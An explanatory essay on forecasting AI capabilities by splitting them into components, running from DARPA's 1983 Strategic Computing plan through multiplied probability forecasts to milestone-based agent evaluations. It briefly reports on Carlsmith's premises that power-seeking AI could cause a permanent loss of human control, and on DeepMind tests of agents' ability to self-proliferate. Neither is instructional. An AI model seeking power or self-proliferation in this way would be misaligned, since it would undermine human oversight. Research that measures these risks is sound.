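In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, issued *Strategic Computing*, a plan for a programme to create machine intelligence. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The plan's main chart is a stack with three military applications near the top: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for naval commanders. The layer below holds the abilities they need, including vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human experts. The lower layers are, in descending order, computer designs, microchips and shared facilities.

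DARPA started with the applications it wanted and worked out what technology they would need. One was a vehicle that could find its own way across up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated that its navigation software would need about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rule applications a second. Expert systems at the time averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Interpreting the camera images would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million.

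The vision figure came from scaling up laboratory experiments. In one, a cart steering itself down a corridor needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to compute 15,000 times faster. The laboratory machine ran a million instructions a second, so the vehicle would need 15 billion a second, which is within DARPA's range. The calculation assumes that a method that works in a corridor will work outdoors if it runs fast enough.

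DARPA insisted that its timelines were not a closed PERT chart, because it wanted room for discoveries. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, describes the disagreement behind this disclaimer. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought that demanding specific results in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark what they would find. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed applications and dates that he could sell to Congress. The dates were also negotiated. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule and then "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for something in between.

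### The components and the applications

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and later stopped paying for it. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records, but they judged the results independently.

| Component | Final target in the 1983 plan | Outcome according to Roland and Shiman |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar, by 1992 | Target exceeded |
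| Natural language | A system that understands streams of text and helps several users plan, by 1993 | Milestones for vocabulary and error rate exceeded |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment, by 1992 | Target dropped by 1987 |
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second | Custom systems improved, but the general-purpose tool failed |

Computer hardware also advanced quickly, although budget cuts delayed some deliveries. Faster machines improved computer vision less than DARPA had hoped. They could process the incoming images, but researchers had no algorithms that could interpret the images as quickly and accurately as people do.

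The results were roughly the reverse of what the chart implied for these two applications. Battle management did well despite the trouble with expert systems. By 1987 an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters was doing in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely to monitor the readiness of its ships. Roland and Shiman call this programme the most successful of the original applications. The system was only the first of five planned for the headquarters, but it worked without the general-purpose tool or anything like 30,000 rules. The pilot's assistant, which should have benefited from the progress in speech, reached demonstrations in simulators, but the Air Force never put it into its fighters.

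The vehicle made real progress before DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, steering by sight for 870 of them and by dead reckoning for the rest. In summer 1987 it crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, and that November it averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic bins. But its vision was unreliable. Time magazine reported that it confused shadows and logs. The engineers needed one road-following program for flat ground and another for hills, and the second failed on curves. A third handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

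### Why the components did not add up

One reason was that DARPA started the applications and the component research at about the same time, although the applications were supposed to use what the component researchers produced. Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984. Five of the vision groups that were meant to supply the company got their contracts only after the vehicle's first public run. Because demonstrations were due every few months, the engineers bought components off the shelf and wrote narrow software to pass the next test.

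The components that did arrive also did not fit together, because each group had its own programming languages and conventions. Carnegie Mellon University, which was responsible for combining the vision work, eventually concluded that it was easier to write what it needed itself, because software developed in a laboratory tended to fail outdoors. This is another example of the integration gap, with the added difficulty that the chart showed vision as a single component when, with the methods of the time, it was many separate problems. DARPA expected a general vision package that any application could use, but by 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers had concluded that no single perception system could handle every kind of road.

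Politics and money make the vehicle an imperfect test of the forecast. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle and showed little interest, whereas the Navy had helped to design its system and tested it on live data. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the history, suggests that many of the goals may simply have been premature. That is plausible for the vehicle, since five driverless vehicles completed a 212 km desert course in a DARPA race in October 2005, twelve years after the plan's last milestone.

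The 1983 plan called for a vision system by 1988 that could match landmarks with maps, so that a vehicle would know where it was. The vehicles in the 2005 race instead got their position mainly from GPS satellites and followed coordinates that the organisers supplied. They therefore did not need landmark recognition, although it would still matter to a military vehicle whose enemy could jam the satellite signal.

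Carnegie Mellon's own vehicles bypassed other items. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. It turned camera and range-finder readings directly into a steering direction, without being programmed to look for the edges of the road. Roland and Shiman note that the university's second vehicle used neural networks, which the DARPA programme had discounted, and reached 62 miles (100 km) an hour on the highway. A notebook computer controlled the third. Notebooks of the early 1990s ran far fewer than the plan's 10 billion instructions a second, so the plan had greatly overestimated the computing needed to stay on a road. These vehicles did not perform the harder task of driving across open country and reporting on an enemy.

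### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but that they would not be exclusively chess players: "They will be programs of general intelligence". Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

Hofstadter labelled this a speculation and gave no date. He based it on psychologists' finding that chess masters do not look much further ahead than weaker players. Masters see the board in meaningful groups of pieces and consider only a few promising moves. Hofstadter thought that this kind of perception was central to general intelligence, and that a machine with enough of it to beat a champion would therefore be able to use it for other purposes too.

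IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by a different method. A chess program of this type considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula and chooses the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking $d$ moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) means examining about $35^d$ positions. A standard shortcut discards lines that cannot affect the choice, which at best reduces this to about $35^{d/2}$. Looking one move further then takes about six times as much computing. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, examined about 200 million positions a second.

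After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he added, but a machine could bypass deep thinking just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In a 2023 interview, he said that a series of machine successes had shaken his beliefs about the mind, and he named Kasparov's defeat as an early one, followed by successes in Go and translation.

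He mistakenly treated the way people play chess as the only way to play it well. Forecasters who ignored the components did better. Chess programs had improved fairly steadily as computers got faster, and in 1990 Ray Kurzweil extrapolated that trend and expected a machine to beat the world champion around 1998.

### Language without the pipeline

Understanding a sentence seems to take several steps. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example that became famous among translation researchers. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." To understand that sentence, a program has to parse it (work out its grammatical structure), choose the right sense of "pen" (a child's playpen), identify which box "the box" refers to, and combine the results into a representation of the meaning.

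For decades, researchers treated these steps as separate problems with their own data sets and competitions, and engineers often connected the resulting programs in a pipeline. If four steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the pipeline is right only 66% of the time. A forecaster who assumed this design would have expected good translation only after every step became very reliable. Bar-Hillel went further and concluded that a high-quality translator would need a universal encyclopedia, because choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of the relative sizes of pens and toy boxes. He dismissed the idea of such an encyclopedia as chimerical.

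Machine translation improved without a parser or a separate program for word sense. In the early 1990s, IBM researchers built systems that learned from millions of translated sentences which words and phrases tend to correspond. Carpuat and Wu (2005), in *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical Machine Translation*, added a state-of-the-art word-sense program to such a system and found that it did not make the translations better. Researchers had been measuring how well these programs chose between dictionary senses. Two years later, Carpuat and Wu did improve the translations by redesigning the program to choose among the translation system's own candidate phrases instead.

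Neural networks then removed most of the remaining divisions. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained a network to read a whole English sentence and produce a French one, word by word. Training adjusts the network to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the English sentence and $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of a human translation. The only feedback is how much probability the network gave to the correct next word. Nobody labels the grammar, the senses or what the pronouns refer to. On a standard test, this system scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based one. In 2016, Google reported that its neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based predecessor, as judged by people on isolated simple sentences. Large language models train in nearly the same way, by predicting the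 next word of ordinary text, and a single model can translate, summarise and answer questions.

### The Winograd schema test

Reference, one of the old components, became a test of machine understanding in its own right. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed asking machines what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar does not help, and the designers tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from word statistics. They thought a machine that did well would very probably be doing something that we would call thinking in a person.

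At the only formal contest, in July 2016, the best program got 58% on a preliminary round of similar questions. A $25,000 prize required at least 90%, about the level people reach. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90.1% on the standard set. They had taken a language model trained on general text and trained it further on tens of thousands of similar questions written by crowdworkers.

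Some of the test's designers helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023), which accepts that language models beat the test but denies that this showed common sense. *Back to Square One* (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that results fell sharply when a model had to get both sentences of a pair right, and that the wording alone gave away the answers to some questions. These criticisms applied to the models of 2019 to 2021 and are little evidence about current ones, but they show that a test can stop measuring a component just when forecasters begin to rely on it.

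Google's neural translator went into service in autumn 2016, a few months after the best entry in a pronoun-resolution contest scored 58%. Hundreds of millions of people were using greatly improved translation before any program could reliably identify what "it" referred to. The translator still made pronoun errors, which a perfect translator would not make. But a forecaster who treated reliable pronoun resolution as a prerequisite would have predicted useful translation about three years too late.

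### Were the components there all along?

A defender of the old list of prerequisites can reply that the networks may have learned to parse, choose word senses and resolve pronouns in internal computations that nobody had examined, in which case they did not bypass these prerequisites.

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), Hewitt and Manning studied language models that had never seen a labelled parse. These models represent each word as a long list of numbers. Hewitt and Manning found a simple transformation of those numbers under which the distance between two words roughly matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick examined the successive layers of one model. Information about parts of speech was easiest to extract from the early layers,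 followed in later layers by grammatical structure, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Engineers used to connect their programs for these tasks in roughly the same order.

However, these studies use a probe, a small program trained to read a property from the model's internal numbers, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) tested this by erasing a property from the numbers and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. Erasing part-of-speech information made it much worse, but across properties, how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

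So the reply is at least partly right about language, and Bar-Hillel was right that a translator has to know something about pens and boxes. The reply fails for Hofstadter's forecast, because nobody could find general intelligence inside Deep Blue. It also fails for landmark recognition, which GPS replaced with a quite different method.

The reply matters less than it seems to for someone tracking a capability, because a component that develops in the same network and during the same training as the whole task gives no warning, even if it is necessary. Barnett and Thiergart had warned of this case. A real component may not appear before the whole task can be done, or may not appear in a form that anyone can test separately. Poor scores on the components are then weak evidence that the whole task is far off, so it is safer to test the whole task directly as well.

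A forecaster can allow for false prerequisites by giving a probability that the component is necessary at all. Let $q$ be that probability, $p$ the chance that the component exists by some date, and $w$ the chance that the whole arrives by then if the component is not needed. If $p$ does not depend on whether the component is necessary, the chance that the whole arrives by that date is at most

$$qp + (1-q)w$$

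Suppose $p$ is 10% and $w$ is 40%. A forecaster who is certain that the component is necessary can put the risk no higher than 10%. The limit rises to 16% at 80% confidence and to 25% at 50% confidence. Better tests of the component improve the estimate of $p$, but they do not show whether the component is necessary.

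## Multiplying the chances of each step in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI

Sometimes a forecaster can't date the components of a capability but can estimate how likely each is to exist by a certain year. Multiplying those probabilities is supposed to give the chance that all the components will exist by then. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten events and got 0.4%. The paper was an entry in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The contest's judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

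The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can quickly learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and do them for roughly the cost of human labor or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI". They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, so an AI as capable as a person would not count if it cost $1,000 an hour. They also required the systems to be at work on a large scale by 2043.

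### Ten events and their product

The chance that several events all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1})$$

Each probability is therefore conditional on success at every earlier step. The paper gives these figures, with a second set for 2100:

| Event | By 2043 | By 2100 |
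|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
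| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The five technical events have a 1.1% chance of all happening by 2043, and the five about avoiding disruption have a 38% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the 2100 figure as evidence that their method does not always produce tiny probabilities.

The step with the lowest probability is cutting the cost of running AGI. The forecasters estimated that a human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best AI chips of 2023. That cost would have to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better hardware to provide a factor of 10 to 100, so most of the saving would have to come from software that needs far less computation than a brain. Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need,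 so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more.

This step depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier work they criticise, had put it at about $10^{15}$ operations a second. One of those 2023 chips could do that for about $2.50 an hour, so the cost condition would be no obstacle. Removing that condition raises the product to 2.5%.

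The forecast gives the learning step a 40% chance because people acquire skills through practice that takes time in the real world. A pastry chef improves by baking one soufflé after another, and a faster computer would not shorten the baking time. AGI that learned complex jobs at the human pace would need 20 to 30 years of practice and would miss the deadline. To meet it, AGI would have to learn from simulations, from recordings of people at work, or by having many copies practise in parallel.

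Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding that delay.

### When the steps depend on one another

Suppose a project has three steps, each with a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the project has a 22% chance. Now suppose the field is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each step has a 90% chance in the easy case and a 30% chance in the hard one. Each step still has a 60% chance on its own, but the project's chance is now 38%. Success at the first step makes it more likely that the field is easy, which raises the chance of the second to 75%. Success at both raises the chance of the third to 84%. A forecaster who multiplied the three 60% figures would therefore underestimate the project's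 chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handled one such dependence well. They separately estimated a 51% chance of making enough chips and a 57% chance of building enough power plants, which multiply to 29%. But both chances depend on how much computing AGI needs. Both tasks are easy if it needs little and nearly impossible if it needs a huge amount. They therefore worked out the joint chance at each level of need, and the average was 46%.

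The forecast also leaves out a dependence between its cost and production steps. The production step comes after the cost step, so it should consider only AGI that costs less than $25 an hour. Yet three of its seven equally likely estimates of the number of silicon wafers needed are 100 million or more. The forecast assumes that each wafer holds 50 chips, a chip costs about $2.50 an hour to run, and AGI does a trillion hours of work a year, so 100 million wafers would cost about $110 for each hour of work. Unless chips become much cheaper without becoming faster, the cost step has already excluded these cases. Removing them from the production step raises the chance of producing enough chips and power from 46% to 79%.

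The 16% for cost is also fragile. The paper's calculation puts scenarios with a combined probability of 10% at exactly $25 an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count them as too expensive. Counting them as cheap enough raises the figure to 26%. Together, the two small corrections nearly triple the product to 1.1%, slightly above the limit in the paper's title. That is still far below the judges' range, so the corrections don't refute the argument.

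### Changing the assumptions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers. A reader who thinks a step is unnecessary should set it to 100%. If several steps would almost certainly succeed or fail together, the reader should keep the least likely and set the others to 100%. Applied to the original figures, such changes have these effects:

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
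| None | 0.4% |
| Robots are not needed | 0.7% |
| Neither robots nor faster learning is needed | 1.7% |
| Cost, robots and production succeed or fail together | 1.4% |
| All five technical steps succeed or fail together | 6% |
| Every figure rises by ten percentage points, to at most 100% | 2.3% |
| Every step is half as likely to fail | 12% |

Changing one step makes little difference unless that step has a very low probability, but small changes to all ten compound, so a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about each step will be far too pessimistic about the whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders emphasise how hard it is to get above 10%. Even doubling all five technical figures, up to a maximum of 100%, and ruling out any deliberate slowdown gives only 14%.

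The answer also depends on what is being forecast, because a dangerous capability does not need to be cheap enough to replace most workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that the cost per hour would hardly matter for a single catastrophic act, such as designing a lethal virus. Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, their own estimates multiply to 9%. Their 0.4% therefore does not support their conclusion that the world has 20 years before the gravest risks become pressing.

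### What has happened to the steps since 2023

Chip production has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In early 2023, Nvidia's sales to data centres were about $4 billion a quarter and had been growing by about 50% a year, which they called a "blistering rate". At that rate, sales would have reached about $11 billion by late 2025. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Higher prices account for part of the increase, so the number of wafers grew less than revenue.

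The price of using AI has fallen quickly too. The paper noted that one request to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could cost up to $2. At OpenAI's list price in August 2025, its successor GPT-5 could read an equally long prompt for about 4 cents, although it often wrote long chains of reasoning that cost extra. Hardware that improves by 27% a year, the rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured, would not have halved the price in that time, so most of the drop must have come from elsewhere, probably from more efficient models and competition. This is some evidence for the route they thought most likely, in which software needs much less computation than a brain.

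Self-driving cars were one of their main reasons for doubting that researchers would find the algorithms. They wrote that it was "not obvious" that AI would drive as cheaply and as well as people by 2043. By April 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. But General Motors had stopped funding its own driverless taxis a few months earlier, and Waymo served only a few cities. The paper's general point, that a promising demonstration can come many years before a reliable product, still describes this industry well.

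In September 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for hacking, which is evidence about the learning step. People take years to become expert hackers, and Astra appeared three and a half years after GPT-4. A model can practise hacking on thousands of computers at once, so Astra is weaker evidence about jobs that involve physical work or dealing with people.

OpenAI's voluntary pauses over Astra support including a step for deliberate delay. A delay of a few weeks would have little effect on a forecast for 2043, but developers will evidently slow down sometimes when a model alarms them.

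This evidence is a reason to raise several of the technical probabilities together, since the same investment and research drive most of the progress.

### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by dividing the campaign into six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%. According to Morris (2016), Silver's team compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose earlier campaigns had faded.

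Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so his win alone does not prove that the estimate was bad. The estimates from March 2016 are more revealing. Trump had passed four stages by then, and a 50% chance of passing each of two more implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He says the forecaster can err by using unconditional probabilities, overlooking other ways to reach the outcome, or giving every stage a middling probability because a high one sounds overconfident.

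Yudkowsky thinks Silver mainly made the first error. A candidate who has survived scrutiny and won early states is stronger than the candidate Silver had in mind in August. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule tend to update too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

If an outcome that takes ten steps has a true chance of 90%, the steps must average about 99%, and few people are comfortable giving all ten steps probabilities that high instead of middling ones. Yudkowsky calculated that the markets' 74% required roughly 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other.

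Silver later accepted that he had made a serious mistake, but described it differently. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing that the early forecasts "weren't based on a statistical model". Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Silver also suggested that he should have started from a 10% to 12% chance. With six equally likely stages, that requires a probability of about 69% for each stage instead of 50%. The difference would be hard to notice when judging any one stage.

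### Does the charge apply to the AGI forecast?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about Silver's error and asked whether their own framework was a trick. They answered that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they had estimated conditional probabilities throughout. For example, they expected that in a world close to AGI, companies would build chip factories much faster than in 2023, and the risk of war and regulation would be higher.

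Those adjustments are probably too small. They assumed that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. But they also estimated only about a 1% chance that all five technical steps would succeed. If all five did succeed, progress would have been much faster than they expected, and AGI might arrive well before the last five years. They concede that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should greatly lower their estimates of the chances that war, pandemic or depression will derail it.

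The third error may be the most important, and they don't discuss it. One of their guiding principles is to avoid extreme confidence. They found it hard to go above 80% for avoiding a delay from war, or close to 100% for avoiding one from pandemics. But multiplying ten cautious estimates gave them an extreme total of 0.4%. In an appendix they reply that this may be less extreme than it looks, because the future contains many more ways to miss AGI than to reach it. They list 20 ways to miss it and two ways to reach it, then admit that someone could as easily list them the other way round.

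### The case for chains of probabilities

The product rule itself is sound, and critics of the method don't dispute it. The disagreement is about whether people can supply the right numbers. Yudkowsky recommends avoiding the method altogether, and his harshest example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics would work. (Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.)

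Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends multiplying the chances of each step as a way to make people think through the steps and avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go better than they usually do. In his own estimate for cryonics, he had used conditional probabilities and left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for reasons to doubt it. Because he had listed the steps, readers could see exactly where they disagreed with him. After they challenged his figures, he removed the steps he thought almost certain to succeed and reduced the allowance for unknown problems.

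One reply to Yudkowsky's post shows how hard it is to estimate each step's probability on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that cryonic freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also improve the chances of revival. Someone estimating about 30 probabilities would have to think through such explanations for each one.

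Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known use of the method on AI risk. It asks whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and splits the question into six premises:

1. It becomes feasible to build systems that are capable, able to plan and aware of their situation: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
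3. Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Among reviewers who gave their own probabilities, overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Their probabilities for each premise show whether two reviewers disagree about when powerful AI will arrive or about how hard it will be to control, which a single number from each would not. This breakdown is useful even to someone who distrusts the overall estimates. But it doesn't help anyone decide which estimate to believe, and the range is so wide that most of the reviewers must be badly wrong.

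### Experiments on splitting up a judgement

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested whether people judge better when they break a question into parts. They randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated unfamiliar quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. The other estimated the parts, such as the number of families and the share with a camera, and the researchers did the arithmetic. The second group was more accurate, especially on questions people knew little about.

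Later work found that this advantage has limits. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed 15 problems from earlier studies. Splitting a question helped on the nine where the answer was very large and uncertain, but not on the other six. Their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, showed the same pattern, and splitting often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. In a 2001 review, MacGregor advised forecasters to split a question only when they can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. He also warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

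AGI by 2043 follows only part of that advice. A semiconductor specialist such as Sanders can probably judge progress in chips better than the arrival of AGI, but the chance of inventing unknown algorithms is no easier to estimate than the overall chance of AGI. These experiments also tested estimates of quantities with known answers, not chains of conditional probabilities.

Studies of how people judge lists of causes are closer to the forecasting problem. For *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. To match the first group's answers, they should have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems",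 but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. People given a list of steps are therefore likely to give too little weight to obstacles and alternative routes that the list omits.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained such results in *Support Theory* by proposing that people judge an event's description and not only the event itself, so naming its parts makes it seem more likely. Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause at 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Natural causes actually accounted for about 92% of deaths, so naming the parts made the students' estimate for natural causes more accurate and their estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

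Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name five ways progress could be derailed and give them a combined 62% chance of preventing AGI by 2043, even if every technical step succeeds. Support theory predicts that they would have given a lower figure if they had asked only whether something would derail progress. Listing the five may have reminded them of real dangers or made delay seem more likely than it is. A forecaster can at least find the difference by estimating the overall chance of derailment before splitting it up, and then work out why the two answers disagree.

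## Estimating an AI agent's chance at a whole task from its milestones

An AI agent is a model inside software that prompts it repeatedly, so that it can use tools and work through a task in many steps. Testers can run an agent as often as their budget allows, so they can measure its chance of completing a task instead of asking experts to judge it. But if the task is long, the agent may fail every time, and a score of zero gives little information about how close it is to succeeding. After ten failures in ten runs, testers can be 97.5% confident only that the true success rate is below 31%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,700 failures in a row.

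Pass-or-fail scores also leave out partial success. In *FACET* (2026), which tests agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, agents met 89% of the requirements but completed only 21% of the runs. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) found a similar gap in healthcare office work, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of subtasks but 52% of whole tasks in one setting. On a long enough task, an agent that passes 90% of the subtasks could score zero, the same score as an agent that passes none.

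### The milestone method

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate success rates too low to observe. They divided a task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, they set up a state in which the agent had already passed all the earlier ones, and ran it several times from there. They then multiplied the success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also multiplied probabilities in their estimate for AGI, but here testers measure each factor.

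Suppose a task has four steps and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each, so it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 runs. In 100 full runs, testers would almost certainly see no success. If they instead ran the agent 100 times from a prepared state at the start of each step, they would see about ten successes per step, and the product of the four success rates would usually be within a factor of two of the agent's true chance at the whole task.

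Phuong and colleagues used the method on tests of self-proliferation, which covers abilities such as acquiring resources and setting up infrastructure without human help. On one task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones. They put the upper limit on each model's chance of completing one trial of the task at less than one in 2,700.

The limit can be that low after only 40 failures because it comes from multiplying the success rates at four milestones. The calculation starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After ten failures at a milestone, the expected success rate there is 1 in 12, and multiplying four such rates gives about 1 in 20,700. The limit is higher than this because it is the top of a 97.5% range. Testers who ran only the whole task would need about 10,000 failures to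 support a similar limit.

### Comparing the estimates with measured success rates

A multiplied estimate is hard to check on a task that no agent ever completes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) therefore used ten easier tasks, mostly involving programming, logic and arithmetic, with two to eight milestones each. The researchers ran GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 on each whole task 100 times and from each milestone 100 times. To start from a later milestone, they reused the agent's own successful runs up to that point.

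They scored the whole runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run counted only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer mattered. Five of the ten tasks show the difference:

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Measured, strict rule | Measured, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a program | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
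| Follow a chain of puzzles | 5 | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate amounts of a gas | 2 | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse sales data | 2 | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule the method worked well, and only one measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten measured rates fell outside it. Two of those seven were outside by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100 runs. But the estimate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks, so the downward bias is probably real.

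The method's estimates were too low because agents often got the right answer without passing every milestone in order. On the gas calculation, this happened in 33 of the 100 runs. The product gives the chance of success by one route, but the agent may use any route. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend on one another. They expect a larger error on more open-ended work, such as debugging a big program, which may have several sensible starting points.

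Later results also show agents succeeding after a failed step. *Prefix Executability* (2026) reports that an agent using software tools succeeded in 148 of one set of 200 runs, and that it had made an invalid move along the way in 138 of those successes. In one case, the agent tried to delete a contact, was refused, looked up the identifier it needed and tried again. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a test of scientific image reconstruction, Claude Opus 4.6 completed three of the 22 tasks for which it had failed separate tests of both planning and programming, and five of the seven for which it had passed both.

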